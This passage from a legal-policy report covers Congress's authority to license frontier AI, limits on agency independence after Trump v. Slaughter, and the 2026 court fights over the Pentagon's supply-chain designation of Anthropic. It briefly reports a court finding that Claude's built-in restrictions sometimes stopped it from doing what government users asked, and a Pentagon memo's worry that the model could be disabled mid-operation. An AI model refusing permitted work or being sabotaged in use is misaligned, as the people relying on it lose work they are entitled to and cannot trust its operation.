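Even with a fair procedure, an official needs authority from Congress to refuse or suspend a license. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, the Court said, did not let the agency push the industry from coal toward other sources. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

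Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier AI would be a major question, citing more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the power to license it. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law mainly helps the government obtain supplies for national defense, so it would be a poor basis for keeping a product off the market.

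A careful statute would expressly authorize an agency to refuse and suspend licenses, and would state the license's scope, the required findings and whether officials can act before a hearing. Congress would not have to list every technical requirement, but leaving too much to later rules would cause delay. Two White House reviews and the usual comment period can take 210 to 240 days, by Mark and Scher's figures. They want Congress to exempt the agency from both the reviews and the comment period. Suspending one license does not require a new rule, so Congress could avoid much of the delay by putting the grounds for suspension in the statute.

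### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Several proposals, including the 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework and ControlAI's plan for a commission like the Securities and Exchange Commission, would put an independent body in charge of licensing. Congress used to protect such bodies by allowing the president to remove their members only for cause, such as neglect of duty, but it probably can no longer do so for an AI regulator.

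On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from removal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive power, which the president must control. An agency that licensed AI models would do at least the first two.

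On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, so it is uncertain whether the judges and appeals board in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill could be protected from removal.

A president could therefore fire a commissioner for suspending a favored company's license, or for refusing to suspend a critic's. The Congressional Research Service lists some partial substitutes. Congress could require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a commissioner from the minority party. But a commission that needs votes from both parties may be slow to stop a dangerous model, and one that lacks a quorum cannot stop it. Congress could instead let a single official issue a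 short-term emergency order and require a commission vote to extend it. The president would still control that official, so developers would depend mainly on the courts for protection against politically motivated orders.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, two courts differed in how they treated a claim that officials had used a security power as punishment. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to permit their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

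Anthropic challenged one of them, along with the February 27 orders, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance," and a Pentagon memo cited its statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The government's actions also did not fit its claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models. Just after the formal designation, a senior official told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal.

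Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the designation, because the government had shown no emergency. In a reply, the company could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

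The other designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld it 2-1 on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The majority found a real security concern, since restrictions built into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also accepted that Anthropic was notified only after the designation. The law allows the Pentagon to delay notice when it finds an urgent national security need, and the majority said that Anthropic then had a fair chance to respond.

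The courts were reviewing designations under different statutes, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. The officials' own words and their continued attempts to buy Claude strongly support Lin's finding of retaliation. The Washington majority's stronger point is that the Pentagon may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not punish Anthropic across the economy.

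The government has more freedom when it decides what to buy than when it regulates what a company may sell to others. Suspending a developer's license is regulation, so the Pentagon's victory would not automatically protect the suspension. But judges could show the same deference to officials who cite national security, and the AI Kill Switch Act would send developers' challenges to the same appeals court in Washington.

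A written explanation would help a court detect retaliation, though officials who avoided public insults would leave less evidence than Hegseth did. How quickly courts act also matters. Lin's court blocked the measures before it in March, about a month after the announcement. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, describing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation stayed in force for more than six months before the court ruled, even though the case was expedited.

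Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The September decision was still the latest ruling at that point.
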